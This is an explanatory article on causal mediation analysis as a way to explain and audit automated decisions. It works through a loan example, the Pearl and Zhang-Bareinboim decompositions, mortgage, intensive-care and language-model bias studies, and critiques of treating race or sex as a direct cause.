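# Causal mediation analysis as a way of explaining automated decisions

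## Direct and indirect effects, and why they are offered as explanations

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for studying how one factor affects an outcome. An analyst splits the effect into a part that runs directly from the factor to the outcome and a part that runs through variables in between. Epidemiologists, psychologists and other social scientists have long used these methods to study drugs, teaching programmes and hiring. More recently, researchers have proposed using them to explain automated decisions.

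Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. The applicant belongs to a group that the bank approves less often than others and whose members earn less on average. Group membership may have affected the decision directly, if the software treats people with the same income differently depending on their group. It may also have affected the decision through income, if membership lowered the applicant's earnings and the software refused the applicant as it would have refused anyone else with that income. The applicant would have a different complaint in each case, but the refusal letter would look the same.

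### The structural causal model

Telling the two routes apart requires a description of how the decision came about, usually a structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, apply this model to automated decisions such as lending and hiring. They define it by four components: unobserved variables, whose values come from outside the model; observed variables, whose values come from within it; a function for each observed variable that produces its value from its causes; and a probability distribution over the unobserved variables.

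For the loan, let $X$ be the group (0 or 1), $M$ income and $Y$ the decision (1 for approval). The model has three equations:

$$x = f_X(u_X), \qquad m = f_M(x, u_M), \qquad y = f_Y(x, m, u_Y)$$

The $u$ terms stand for everything else that makes people differ. For income this could be schooling or luck, and for the decision it is the rest of the applicant's file. The model's causal graph has arrows from group to income, from income to the decision, and directly from group to the decision. Income is a mediator because it lies on a path from the factor to the outcome.

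A confounder affects both the factor and the outcome. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hypothetical hiring example, education lowers religious participation and determines whom the company hires. Believers and non-believers are therefore hired at different rates, even though belief itself has no effect on hiring. The part of a gap that a confounder produces is called the spurious effect. The loan example has no confounders, so the gap between its two groups equals the effect of group membership.

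An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that $X$ has the value $x$. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, illustrates the difference with an optional school programme. Students who already like to study on their own may be more likely to enrol, so comparing participants with non-participants would mix the programme's effect on study time with that of the students' prior motivation. Assigning places by lottery would prevent this.

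A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person under a different value of $X$. To compute it in the model, we keep the person's $u$ values, change $x$, and run the equations again. $Y_x(u)$ denotes the result.

The rest of this example uses invented numbers. Income is either high or low, and the probability of high income is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The software approves low-income applicants with probability 0.2 in both groups. It approves high-income applicants with probability 0.8 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. In one set of equations that produces these rates, $u_M$ and $u_Y$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A person has high income if $u_M$ is below the probability of high income in their group, and gets a loan if $u_Y$ is below the approval probability for their group and income.

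Anna and Ben are two refused applicants from group 1. Anna has $u_M = 0.6$ and $u_Y = 0.5$. Her income is low because 0.6 is above 0.5, and the software refuses her because 0.5 is above 0.2. In group 0, her income would have been high and she would have got the loan. Ben has $u_M = 0.3$ and $u_Y = 0.7$, so his income is high in either group. The software refuses him because 0.7 is above 0.6, but it would have approved him in group 0 because 0.7 is below 0.8. Both were refused because of their group, Anna entirely through its effect on her income and Ben entirely through its direct effect on the decision.

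Nobody at the bank sees the $u$ values. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls estimating such unseen outcomes the fundamental challenge of causal inference, because only the outcome of the action taken can be observed. An analyst can infer from Anna's record (group 1, low income, refused) that her $u_M$ is at least 0.5 and her $u_Y$ at least 0.2. Given these bounds, the chance that she would have had a high income in group 0 is 0.6, and the chance that the software would have approved her at that income is 0.75, so the probability that she would have had the loan is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. This figure depends on the equations chosen, since other equations could reproduce every rate in the bank's records and give Anna a different probability.

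### Four effects

The definitions in general use come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Each compares two averages over a population, for a change in the factor from group 0, the reference value, to group 1. $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the incomes a person would have in group 0 and in group 1.

| Effect | Symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $E[Y_1 - Y_0]$ | The group changes and income responds |
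| Controlled direct effect (CDE) | $E[Y_{1,m} - Y_{0,m}]$ | The group changes while everyone has the same stated income $m$ |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | $E[Y_{1,M_0} - Y_0]$ | The group changes while each person keeps the income he or she would have had in group 0 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | $E[Y_{0,M_1} - Y_0]$ | The group stays at 0 while each person takes the income he or she would have had in group 1 |

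A randomised experiment measures the total effect, which can hide opposing direct and indirect effects. Pearl cites a textbook case, a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly. A total effect near zero would not show that the pill is harmless. The total effect would also vary between populations with women's chances of becoming pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship.

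Pearl illustrates the difference between the controlled and the natural direct effect with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the analyst fixes the aspirin at some positive dose. Which effect matters depends on the plan. A doctor who means to prescribe a set dose of aspirin to everyone needs the controlled effect. A manufacturer who hopes to eliminate the headaches needs the natural effect, to find out whether the drug would still work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would without it.

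Pearl also ties the natural direct effect to discrimination law. He quotes a 1996 ruling in which an American appeals court described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. Pearl represents "everything else the same" by the attributes the person would have had under the reference value.

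Indirect effects have no controlled version. An analyst can block the route through income by fixing income, but can't block the direct route from group to decision, because no variable lies on it. Before 2001, Pearl therefore thought the indirect effect had no operational meaning. He solved the problem by leaving the factor at its reference value and changing only the mediator, to the value it would have taken if the factor had changed.

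Both natural effects combine two conditions that cannot hold together for the same person, such as being treated by the software as a member of group 1 while having the income they would have had in group 0. These effects are called cross-world quantities, and no single experiment can measure them.

### The loan example worked through

If the unobserved factors behind group, income and decision are independent of one another, an assumption that no experiment can guarantee, the natural effects follow from ordinary records:

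$$NDE = \sum_m \big[E(Y \mid X{=}1, M{=}m) - E(Y \mid X{=}0, M{=}m)\big]\, P(M{=}m \mid X{=}0)$$

$$NIE = \sum_m E(Y \mid X{=}0, M{=}m)\,\big[P(M{=}m \mid X{=}1) - P(M{=}m \mid X{=}0)\big]$$

These two lines are the mediation formula. The upper line averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each by how common the corresponding income is in group 0. The lower line keeps the approval rates of group 0 and changes only how common each income is.

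In the loan example the controlled direct effect is 0 at low income and -0.2 at high income. Since 80% of group 0 have high income, the natural direct effect is 0.8 × (-0.2) + 0.2 × 0 = -0.16. For the indirect effect, high income becomes less common by 0.3 and low income more common by 0.3, which gives 0.8 × (-0.3) + 0.2 × 0.3 = -0.18. The same results come out of the four approval rates that arise when one combines either group's treatment by the software with either group's incomes:

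| | Incomes of group 0 | Incomes of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software treats applicants as group 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Software treats applicants as group 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The bank actually approves 68% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so the total effect is -0.28. The direct effect is the change from 0.68 to 0.52, or -0.16, and the indirect effect is the change from 0.68 to 0.50, or -0.18.

These two parts sum to -0.34, which overshoots the total by 0.06 because group membership and income interact. The software deducts 0.2 from high earners in group 1 but nothing from low earners. Of every 100 people, 30 would, like Anna, have high income in group 0 and low income in group 1. For each of them, the direct effect includes the 0.2 deduction, and the indirect effect includes the whole fall from 0.8 to 0.2 for losing their high income. But they lose only 0.6 in all, because the deduction doesn't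 apply once their income is low. The sum therefore counts an extra 0.2 for 30% of people, which is 0.06.

An exact relation does hold, and Pearl proved it in 2001. The total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change:

$$TE = NDE - NIE_r$$

For the reverse change, people start in group 1 and the software still treats them as group 1, but their incomes become what they would have been in group 0. Approval rises from 0.40 to 0.52, so $NIE_r$ is 0.12. Subtracting this from the direct effect of -0.16 gives the total effect, -0.28. Starting with the change in income instead is equally valid, but divides the total differently. In a linear model, a change and its reverse have equal effects of opposite sign, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

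Some statisticians define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, here -0.12, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Pearl objected in 2014 that an indirect effect defined this way no longer describes the same direction of change as the total and direct effects, which makes it hard to compare the mediated and direct paths on equal terms.

The mismatch can also go the other way. In Pearl's example, a training programme raises the share of students who pass an exam by 0.46. The natural direct effect is 0.32 and the natural indirect effect, through extra homework, is only 0.035. More than a fifth of the total is included in neither, because homework does little for students unless they are also in the programme. Pearl concludes that about 30% of the gain depends on the programme's ability to stimulate homework, while homework alone, without the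 programme, would explain less than 8%. Both are correct measures of how much homework contributed, but a school that wanted to replace the programme with a homework drive would overestimate the benefit if it relied on the larger one.

Actual lending involves more than one mediator. Pearl defined path-specific effects to isolate the influence that travels along one route. The analyst passes the change along the arrows on that route and keeps reference values on all the others. Suppose group affects neighbourhood, neighbourhood affects income, and all three affect the decision. To isolate the route through neighbourhood and then income, the analyst computes income from the new neighbourhood and the reference value of group. The analyst then computes the decision from that income and the reference values of group and neighbourhood.

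### How the definitions came about

The idea of dividing an influence among paths goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who used it to study the inheritance of coat colour in guinea pigs. In *The Method of Path Coefficients*, Wright (1934) wrote that he first suggested the method in 1918 and that its purpose was to relate the correlations among variables to the functional relations among them. His models were linear. If a unit of $X$ adds $\alpha$ units to $M$, a unit of $M$ adds $\gamma$ units to $Y$, and a unit of $X$ also adds $\beta$ units to $Y$ directly, then the indirect effect is $\alpha\gamma$, the direct effect is $\beta$, and the total effect is their sum.

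Social scientists took up path analysis from the 1960s onwards. The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny gave it its most popular form in 1986, in an article that Zhang and Bareinboim found to have more than 70,000 citations. In this method, researchers regress the outcome on the factor, regress it again with the mediator included, and attribute the drop in the factor's coefficient to mediation. This works if the relations are linear and nothing unobserved affects both mediator and outcome. Kenny and Charles Judd had pointed out the second condition in 1981, but according to Pearl, the 1986 article did not mention it and most researchers in the field ignored it. Randomising the factor does not ensure that the second condition holds. For example, assigning places in a school programme by lottery does not remove whatever makes some students both study more and score higher.

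Robins and Greenland (1992) described this difficulty in general terms for epidemiology in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give biased results, and that a trial that randomises only the exposure cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and intermediate interact to cause disease, even a trial that also randomises a treatment blocking the intermediate cannot separate them. The loan example has this kind of interaction. Robins and Greenland also introduced the pure direct effect, which is another name for the natural direct effect.

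Their result discouraged researchers. Pearl writes that for nine years they considered natural effects empty of empirical content and left them alone. His 2001 paper revived these effects by stating conditions under which data do determine them, and by supplying the formulas above for models of any shape. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) call Pearl's result "path-breaking" in more than one sense.

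### Through what, and how much

Researchers were drawn to such splits as explanations before they were applied to software. Randomised experiments often show that a treatment changes an outcome but not how, a common criticism that Imai (2017) repeated in a talk, *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*. An earlier article with the same main title, by Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), describes the search for causal mechanisms as a fundamental goal of social science.

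The same complaint applies to automated decisions. A common way to explain them is to give each of the model's inputs a feature score, a number for how far that input moved the prediction. For Anna, the scores might attribute most of the refusal to her low income. That would fairly describe how much income affected the software's prediction, but it would not show that her income was low because of her group, since the scores start from the inputs the bank receives. A mediation analysis starts earlier, with the group, and traces the variables through which it affected the decision.

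The answer helps in choosing a remedy. Pearl compares two costly remedies for a gender gap in hiring, gender-blind decisions and equal education, and argues that a policymaker should know in advance which would close more of the gap. The loan figures allow the same comparison. If the software treated everyone as it now treats group 0, the gap of 0.28 would shrink to 0.18. If group 1 had the incomes of group 0 and the software stayed as it is, the gap would shrink to 0.16, so either remedy alone would remove less than half of the gap.

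However, whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the analyst has put in the model. If the bank's analysts had also recorded credit history, and group membership had affected it, they might have found that some of the -0.16 ran through credit history. "Direct" means only "not through any mediator in this model", and an explanation that omits this qualification is too strong.

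Researchers who offer these splits as explanations also disagree about what needs explaining. Zhang and Bareinboim explain a gap between groups, including the part due to confounders. Others want to explain a single prediction, and must decide whether to stop at the model's inputs or go back to the causes of those inputs. Others ask which path operated in a particular past case. The answer differs for Anna and Ben, although the same averages describe them both. When people and AI agents act in turn, researchers explain the outcome of a chain of actions, each of which mediates the effects of the ones before it. Some researchers apply the analysis inside a language model, where the mediators are parts of the model's computation and the outcome is the text it produces.

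## Explaining a gap between groups by the paths that produce it

The loan example had no confounders, but real records usually have some. For example, one group may be younger than the other, and the software may refuse younger applicants more often regardless of their group. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore set out to explain the whole observed gap, including any part that is not an effect of the group.

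Unlike the size of the gap alone, a split by path lets a regulator tell whether a lender marks applicants down for their group, applies one rule to people with different incomes, or happens to serve groups of different ages. The parts add up exactly to the observed gap, whatever form the decision rule takes, and an outsider with a causal graph and good records of past decisions can estimate them without access to the software.

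### The causal explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim start from a causal graph that they call the standard fairness model. It contains the group $X$, the mediators $M$ and the decision $Y$, and adds confounders $Z$, such as age. The confounders may affect the mediators and the decision, and may be related to the group in any way. For a change from group 0 to group 1, there are three effects:

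| Effect | Symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual direct effect, $DE_{0\to1}(x)$ | $E[Y_{1,M_0} - Y_0 \mid X{=}x]$ | Members of group $x$ go from being treated as group 0 to being treated as group 1, with the mediators they would have had in group 0 |
| Counterfactual indirect effect, $IE_{0\to1}(x)$ | $E[Y_{0,M_1} - Y_0 \mid X{=}x]$ | Members of group $x$ are treated as group 0 throughout, while their mediators change to what they would have been in group 1 |
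| Counterfactual spurious effect, $SE_{0\to1}$ | $E[Y_0 \mid X{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid X{=}0]$ | The difference that would remain between the members of the two groups if all of them had belonged to group 0 |

The direct and indirect effects are Pearl's natural effects, averaged over the members of one group instead of everybody. The spurious effect compares different people under the same condition, so group membership itself cannot produce it. Each effect is zero if the graph has no path of its kind, but it can also be zero when such a path exists. For example, software that favoured group 1 in one region and penalised it in another could have an average direct effect of zero.

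The formula comes from walking from one group's approval rate to the other's in three steps. With the numbers of the loan example, the stops are:

| Average | Whose approval rate | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| $E[Y \mid X{=}0]$ | Group 0 as it is | 0.68 |
| $E[Y_0 \mid X{=}1]$ | Members of group 1, had they belonged to group 0 | 0.68 |
| $E[Y_{0,M_1} \mid X{=}1]$ | Members of group 1 with their own incomes, treated by the software as group 0 | 0.50 |
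| $E[Y \mid X{=}1]$ | Group 1 as it is | 0.40 |

The step from the top line to the next is the spurious effect, here zero. The fall from 0.68 to 0.50 is the indirect effect. The fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is the direct effect of the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0, with its sign turned round. The steps must add up to the whole distance, so

$$E[Y \mid X{=}1] - E[Y \mid X{=}0] = SE_{0\to1} + IE_{0\to1}(1) - DE_{1\to0}(1)$$

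which for the loans reads -0.28 = 0 - 0.18 - 0.10. Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of the equations or on how the unobserved factors are distributed.

The walk can also change the software's treatment before the incomes:

$$E[Y \mid X{=}1] - E[Y \mid X{=}0] = DE_{0\to1}(0) - SE_{1\to0} - IE_{1\to0}(0)$$

This gives -0.28 = -0.16 - 0 - 0.12, the same split as Pearl's relation. Direct treatment accounts for 16 points of the gap in this order but 10 in the other, so anyone who quotes a share should also give the order. In linear models the order again makes no difference.

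All but the top and bottom lines of the walk are counterfactual. Under the standard fairness model, Zhang and Bareinboim show that ordinary records determine them. Writing $P(m \mid 1,z)$ for the share of people with mediator value $m$ among members of group 1 with confounder value $z$, the estimating formulas are:

$$DE_{0\to1}(x) = \sum_{z,m}\big[E(Y \mid 1,m,z) - E(Y \mid 0,m,z)\big]\,P(m \mid 0,z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

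$$IE_{0\to1}(x) = \sum_{z,m}E(Y \mid 0,m,z)\,\big[P(m \mid 1,z) - P(m \mid 0,z)\big]\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$SE_{0\to1} = \sum_{z,m}E(Y \mid 0,m,z)\,P(m \mid 0,z)\,\big[P(z \mid 1) - P(z \mid 0)\big]$$

Each formula changes one ingredient and keeps the others fixed. The formula for the direct effect changes the decision rates, the one for the indirect effect changes the mediators, and the one for the spurious effect changes the confounders. Without confounders, the spurious effect is zero and the other two formulas become the mediation formula. The formulas rely on the assumption that no unobserved factor affects both the mediators and the decision, or links either of them to the group. If such factors exist, the effects cannot be estimated from records alone, and Zhang and Bareinboim turn to a special kind of randomised experiment.

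### A gap without discrimination, and the reverse

Their hiring example shows why the spurious part needs its own term. A rejected applicant sues a company for religious discrimination. The company hires everyone with high education and nobody else. In the simulated version, half the applicants are non-believers with high education, and the other half are believers with low education. Believers also live closer to religious institutions, but the company ignores both address and belief. Because it considers only education, it hires every non-believer and no believer, so the gap in hiring rates is -1.

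An expert witness who applied the older measures would find almost no effect. In 5,000 simulated records, the total effect was -0.014, the natural direct effect 0.015, the natural indirect effect 0.02 and the controlled direct effect 0. These results are correct, but they don't explain to the court why the hiring rate differs by -1 between believers and non-believers. The spurious effect does. The company hires no applicants with low education, whose share rises from 0 among non-believers to 1 among believers. It hires all applicants with high education, whose share falls from 1 to 0. The spurious effect is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 × (-1) = -1, which is the entire gap.

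The printed results are not entirely consistent. The text first gives the gap as 1 and later as -1, but only the negative value fits the definitions. It also lists quantitative input influence among the measures near zero, although it reports a value of -0.33 for that measure.

To compute the spurious effect in this example, the witness needs the hiring rate of non-believers with low education, but the records contain no such people. Someone who knows the company's rule can infer that this rate is zero, but in a lawsuit the parties dispute the rule. Real groups usually overlap more than these do. Where they don't, the estimate depends on extrapolation.

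Conversely, strong influences can offset each other and leave almost no gap. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a system with unobserved confounders in which the gap was 0.0088. The direct effect was -0.81, but the indirect path offset nearly all of it, so an auditor who checked only for equal outcomes would have passed the system.

A further simulation combines direct, indirect and spurious parts. The decision is positive when a weighted sum of group, confounder and mediator, plus random noise, exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0, the gap is 0.3520. In the technical report's policy results, removing the direct path leaves a gap of 0.2773, removing the indirect path leaves 0.3057, and removing the spurious path leaves 0.1209. Subtracting each from 0.3520 gives a direct part of 0.0747, an indirect part of 0.0462 (allowing for rounding) and a spurious part of 0.2311. Recomputing the parts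 from the coefficients in the appendix gives the same values, if the group variable is taken to equal half the confounder. The report's text also calls the spurious part the largest, so its printed sum, 0.0462 + 0.2311 + 0.0747 in the order spurious, indirect, direct, must have swapped the first two terms.

Zhang and Bareinboim obtained the policy results by deleting one term from the formula, but this does not always predict what a reform would do. In the simulated model, a reform that gave group 1 the mediator values of group 0 would leave a gap of 0.3176, slightly larger than the predicted 0.3057, because the effect of the mediator depends on how close a person already is to the threshold. The order of the three reforms stays the same here, with the spurious path still the most important, but it might change if their effects were closer in size.

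### Mortgages and intensive care

In credit, researchers have taken this kind of analysis closest to actual automated decisions. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a single-author preprint, analysed applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, which lenders must report under a federal disclosure law. Lenders denied 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants and 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants. The mediators were income, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio, and a credit score.

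Rajamanickam estimated interventional effects, which draw each applicant's mediators at random from the distribution of a group instead of using that person's own counterfactual values. His indirect effect also treats applicants as Black throughout, whereas Pearl's keeps the reference value. On a sample of 30,000 applications, after adjustment for the income level and minority share of the neighbourhood, he obtained these figures:

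| | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 7.9 | not given |
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

He assigned 2.4 points of the indirect effect to the debt ratio, 1.6 to the credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the loan ratio. If these figures are right, lenders who stopped treating race as a factor would remove about a quarter of the gap. The rest would persist until Black applicants' finances improved or lenders changed how they weigh those finances.

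He then trained a model to predict denials and applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race. Rajamanickam concludes that SHAP understates direct discrimination and hides the larger indirect part among the scores for debt and credit. The point about the indirect part holds here, as it did for Anna's income. The claim about direct discrimination is much weaker, because the interval for the direct effect of 1.9 points runs from 0.1 to 3.6 and so includes 0.8. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.8 describes how a newly trained model uses race and 1.9 describes the decisions that lenders recorded.

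These decisions came from many lenders, so the study does not explain any particular lender's software. The public data also lack credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the stated reason for denial for denied ones. The mediator therefore depends partly on the outcome it should help explain. He expects this to shrink the indirect effect, but scores built from denial reasons could just as well exaggerate the link between credit and denial.

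The identification proof also requires that no unmeasured factor, such as inherited wealth, affect both finances and the lender's decision, although Rajamanickam says that his method tolerates such factors. The proof equates the denial rate among applicants who happen to have certain finances with the rate that would result from giving applicants those finances, and the two rates can differ when such a factor exists. If family wealth reduces debt and also influences lenders in ways the records omit, Black and white applicants with equal debts may differ in wealth, and the direct effect will include the effect of that difference. According to his own sensitivity analysis, a factor modestly associated with both race and denial, by a risk ratio of 1.68, could explain the direct effect away.

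Another mortgage dataset shows how a small gap can combine larger components that offset each other. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) examined 466,566 home loans in Washington State in 2016. The acceptance rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher for non-Asian applicants than for Asian applicants. The estimated direct effect was 3.0 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, but the indirect and spurious components, -0.9 and -1.7 points, offset most of it. The only mediators were income and loan amount, so the direct estimate may include the influence of debts or credit history and is not by itself evidence that lenders responded to race.

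The same masking occurs in hospital data, which record outcomes of care rather than automated decisions. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) applies the decomposition to survival after admission to intensive care, using a database of patients in Australia and New Zealand. The racial gap in survival was near zero, but it combined substantial direct, indirect and spurious effects that worked against one another and changed over time. The indirect effect decreased, while the spurious effect increased up to day 180.

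An earlier study, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025), found that minority patients had a lower risk of death along the direct path. The study's proposed explanation is what happens before admission, rather than doctors favouring minority patients. Minority patients arrived younger, in worse chronic health and more often as emergencies, and they had poorer access to the primary care that could have kept some of them out of intensive care. If a group's members enter intensive care with conditions that others would have had treated earlier, they may survive more often than other patients with similar records. The decomposition was useful mainly because its unexpected result led researchers to examine what happens before admission. Because of these findings, the study introduced a tool that tracks Indigenous patients' excess risk of admission by region.

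### Bias in the world and bias that a model adds

Software that learns from unequal data may copy a gap, shrink it or enlarge it. Turning even accurate predictions into decisions can enlarge a gap. Suppose a model gives every member of group 0 a 51% chance of repaying and every member of group 1 a 49% chance, and the bank lends to anyone above 50%. A gap of two percentage points in the predictions becomes a gap of 100 points in the loans. For each path, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the two sources of the gap, so an auditor can tell how much of a direct or indirect effect the predictions reproduced from the world and how much the cut-off added.

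The problem is harder for generative models. An ordinary credit model replaces only the equation that produces the decision and takes each applicant's income and age from the world, but a language model that writes about a person can make up the income and age as well. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the decomposition to this case. He describes the world and the model by two structural causal models over the same variables and replaces the world's equations with the model's in stages, first for the outcome, then for the mediators, and finally for the group and the confounders. Recomputing the three effects at each stage splits the change in the gap from world to model into nine parts, one for each combination of path and set of replaced equations.

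His study of monthly marijuana use starts with an American health survey that records real people's race, sex, age, education, income and drug use. To replace only the outcome, he keeps a person's other details and has a language model generate their marijuana use. To replace the mediators too, he gives the model only the person's race, sex and age and asks for a short story that mentions education, income and marijuana. A second language model extracts the values from the story. In the last stage, the first model generates all of the person's details. He works in this order partly for convenience, because the reverse order would require fitting a statistical model of the real data.

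Plečko ran this on ten models with openly available weights, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and added datasets on diabetes and on salaries. Where a path put the protected group at a disadvantage in the survey data, the models strengthened the effect in 15% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, and reversed it in 7% to 44%. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their biases than chance would predict, although with so few families the test may have had little power. Two cases show what the split adds (in percentage points, for minority compared with white respondents):

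| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use, survey | -3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | -1.8 |
| Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B supplying mediators and outcome | 4.3 | -0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Diabetes, survey | 5.7 | 2.7 | -5.2 | 3.2 |
| Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B supplying everything | -1.8 | -6.3 | -1.6 | -9.7 |

In the survey, minority respondents use marijuana less than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income. In Gemma's stories they use it more. This reversal is in the direct path, so the incomes and schooling that the model generates for them don't explain it. By contrast, most of Qwen's error on diabetes runs through the mediators, which in this dataset are education, income, body weight and exercise.

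This is the most detailed evidence that the method can show something about current models that a simple comparison of rates cannot. However, the evidence comes from stories, and Plečko did not test whether a model that writes stereotyped stories would also score real applicants in a stereotyped way. He left out closed commercial models because of the cost. The survey figures are themselves causal estimates that depend on his graph, and a person has to draw a new graph for each subject.

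### Whether race or sex can have a direct effect

Every number so far depends on the assumption that race, sex or religion is one variable among others, which an analyst can change while holding the rest in place. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They criticize modularity, the assumption that one can alter one arrow of a causal graph and leave the others as they were. For sex, this requires a trait that exists by itself and then causes differences in occupation, income or treatment. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, so a graph that draws them as consequences of sex is mistaken.

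The direct effect in the mortgage study compares how lenders would treat a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same finances in a similar neighbourhood. If being Black in the United States consists partly in a history of segregated housing and restricted credit, this comparison removes much of what race is. An analyst who calls the remainder the effect of race may then conclude that race matters little. Rajamanickam treats the same problem as a technical limitation. He places neighbourhood before race in the graph, although he grants that neighbourhoods partly reflect racial sorting. He notes that placing it after race would raise the indirect effect and lower the direct one.

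*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) accepts this criticism and changes the comparison. It agrees that most protected attributes, if not all, are social constructs that summarise a history, and adopts Kohler-Hausmann's phrase "fairness given the difference". Instead of changing the protected attribute and holding everything else equal, the method lets the other attributes change with it. It then compares how the system treats people like the complainant with how it treats people in the other group who resemble this adjusted profile. For Anna, the refused applicant with a low income, the usual comparison shows no disparity, because the software approves 20% of low-income applicants in both groups. With her income adjusted to what it would have been in group 0, she is compared with high earners there, of whom the software approves 80%. This comparison accounts for the difference between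 the groups, but it no longer separates direct from indirect effects. It also still needs a causal model to estimate how her income would have changed.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to keep race as a cause by treating it as a summary of more detailed features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. The analyst must state which features make up race and which are its effects. Changing race then means changing the features that make it up. On this view, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that the relation between race and some of these features is not causal, but race can still cause a refusal. This approach makes the dispute explicit but does not end it, because two analysts who disagree about whether neighbourhood is part of race will obtain different direct effects from the same data, and they cannot settle their disagreement by collecting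 more.

The objection also has a narrower answer that applies to software. Where race is one of the inputs, an auditor can change the recorded value, run the program again and observe the result. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) treats a model as causal with respect to its own predictions, whether or not it describes the world correctly. The objection has little force against this test because the test only changes an entry in a file. But the test covers only the direct path from race into the program. An analyst who adds an arrow from race to income is again making a claim about people, so the objection applies.

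The estimating formulas still have some use for someone who fully accepts the objection. They combine observed rates, so a reader can take them as describing how much smaller the gap would be if group 1 had the incomes of group 0 and the bank kept its present approval rates. But a reader who accepts the objection cannot conclude that the rest of the gap is *the* effect of race, or that a small remainder clears the lender.

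### Who decides which paths are acceptable

The formula measures how much each path contributes to the gap, but people have to judge which paths are unfair. In the hiring example, the whole gap runs through education. Whether that excuses the company depends on whether it may require a high level of education for the job.

In Grabowicz and colleagues' account, legislators name the influences that a decision must not have. American civil rights law, for instance, lists race, religion and sex for hiring. Courts usually determine case by case which other features related to a protected attribute a decision-maker may use, by asking whether the business needs them. The researchers' example is graduate admission at Berkeley, which admitted women less often than men. Women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was judged legal even though gender influenced the choice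 of department.

Researchers translate such judgements into labels on the graph. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. The paper marks the direct paths from race and age to the score as not allowed, and the paths through prior offences as allowed because it treats prior offences as a business necessity. These labels are assumptions of the analysis, so someone who believes that the police record offences more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others would label the graph differently and call the same score unfair.

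An allowed path can also carry forbidden influence. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who sets interest rates by the rule $y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$, where $x_1$ is salary and $z$ is race, coded so that white applicants pay less. The officer ignores the applicant's postal code, $x_2$, which has a correlation $r$ with race. If a bank trains a model on these decisions and deletes race from the data to obey the law, the model learns $\beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$. It charges people based on where they live, as a substitute for race, although the officer never did so. If the bank has declared postal code a legitimate factor, checking only the forbidden paths will not reveal this substitution.

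Grabowicz and colleagues would remove the influence of race and leave that of every other feature unchanged, which here gives $\beta_0 - x_1$. Edström and colleagues, building on work by Plečko and Bareinboim, impose a similar limit on the graph by requiring the model's predictions to respond along an allowed path exactly as strongly as the real outcome does. Postal code had no influence of its own on the officer's rates, so it must have none on the model's. Both remedies take the past influence of the permitted features as the standard, so if the officer had also given too much weight to salary, the corrected model would too.

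Blocking a path may also make predictions less accurate, and *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs (2024)* examines this loss path by path. Sometimes no predictor can both remove all influence along the forbidden paths and keep full influence along the allowed ones. The algorithm of Edström and colleagues then offers a compromise, and whoever runs it has to choose how much of each goal to give up.

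## Explaining one prediction: the model's inputs alone, or the causes behind them

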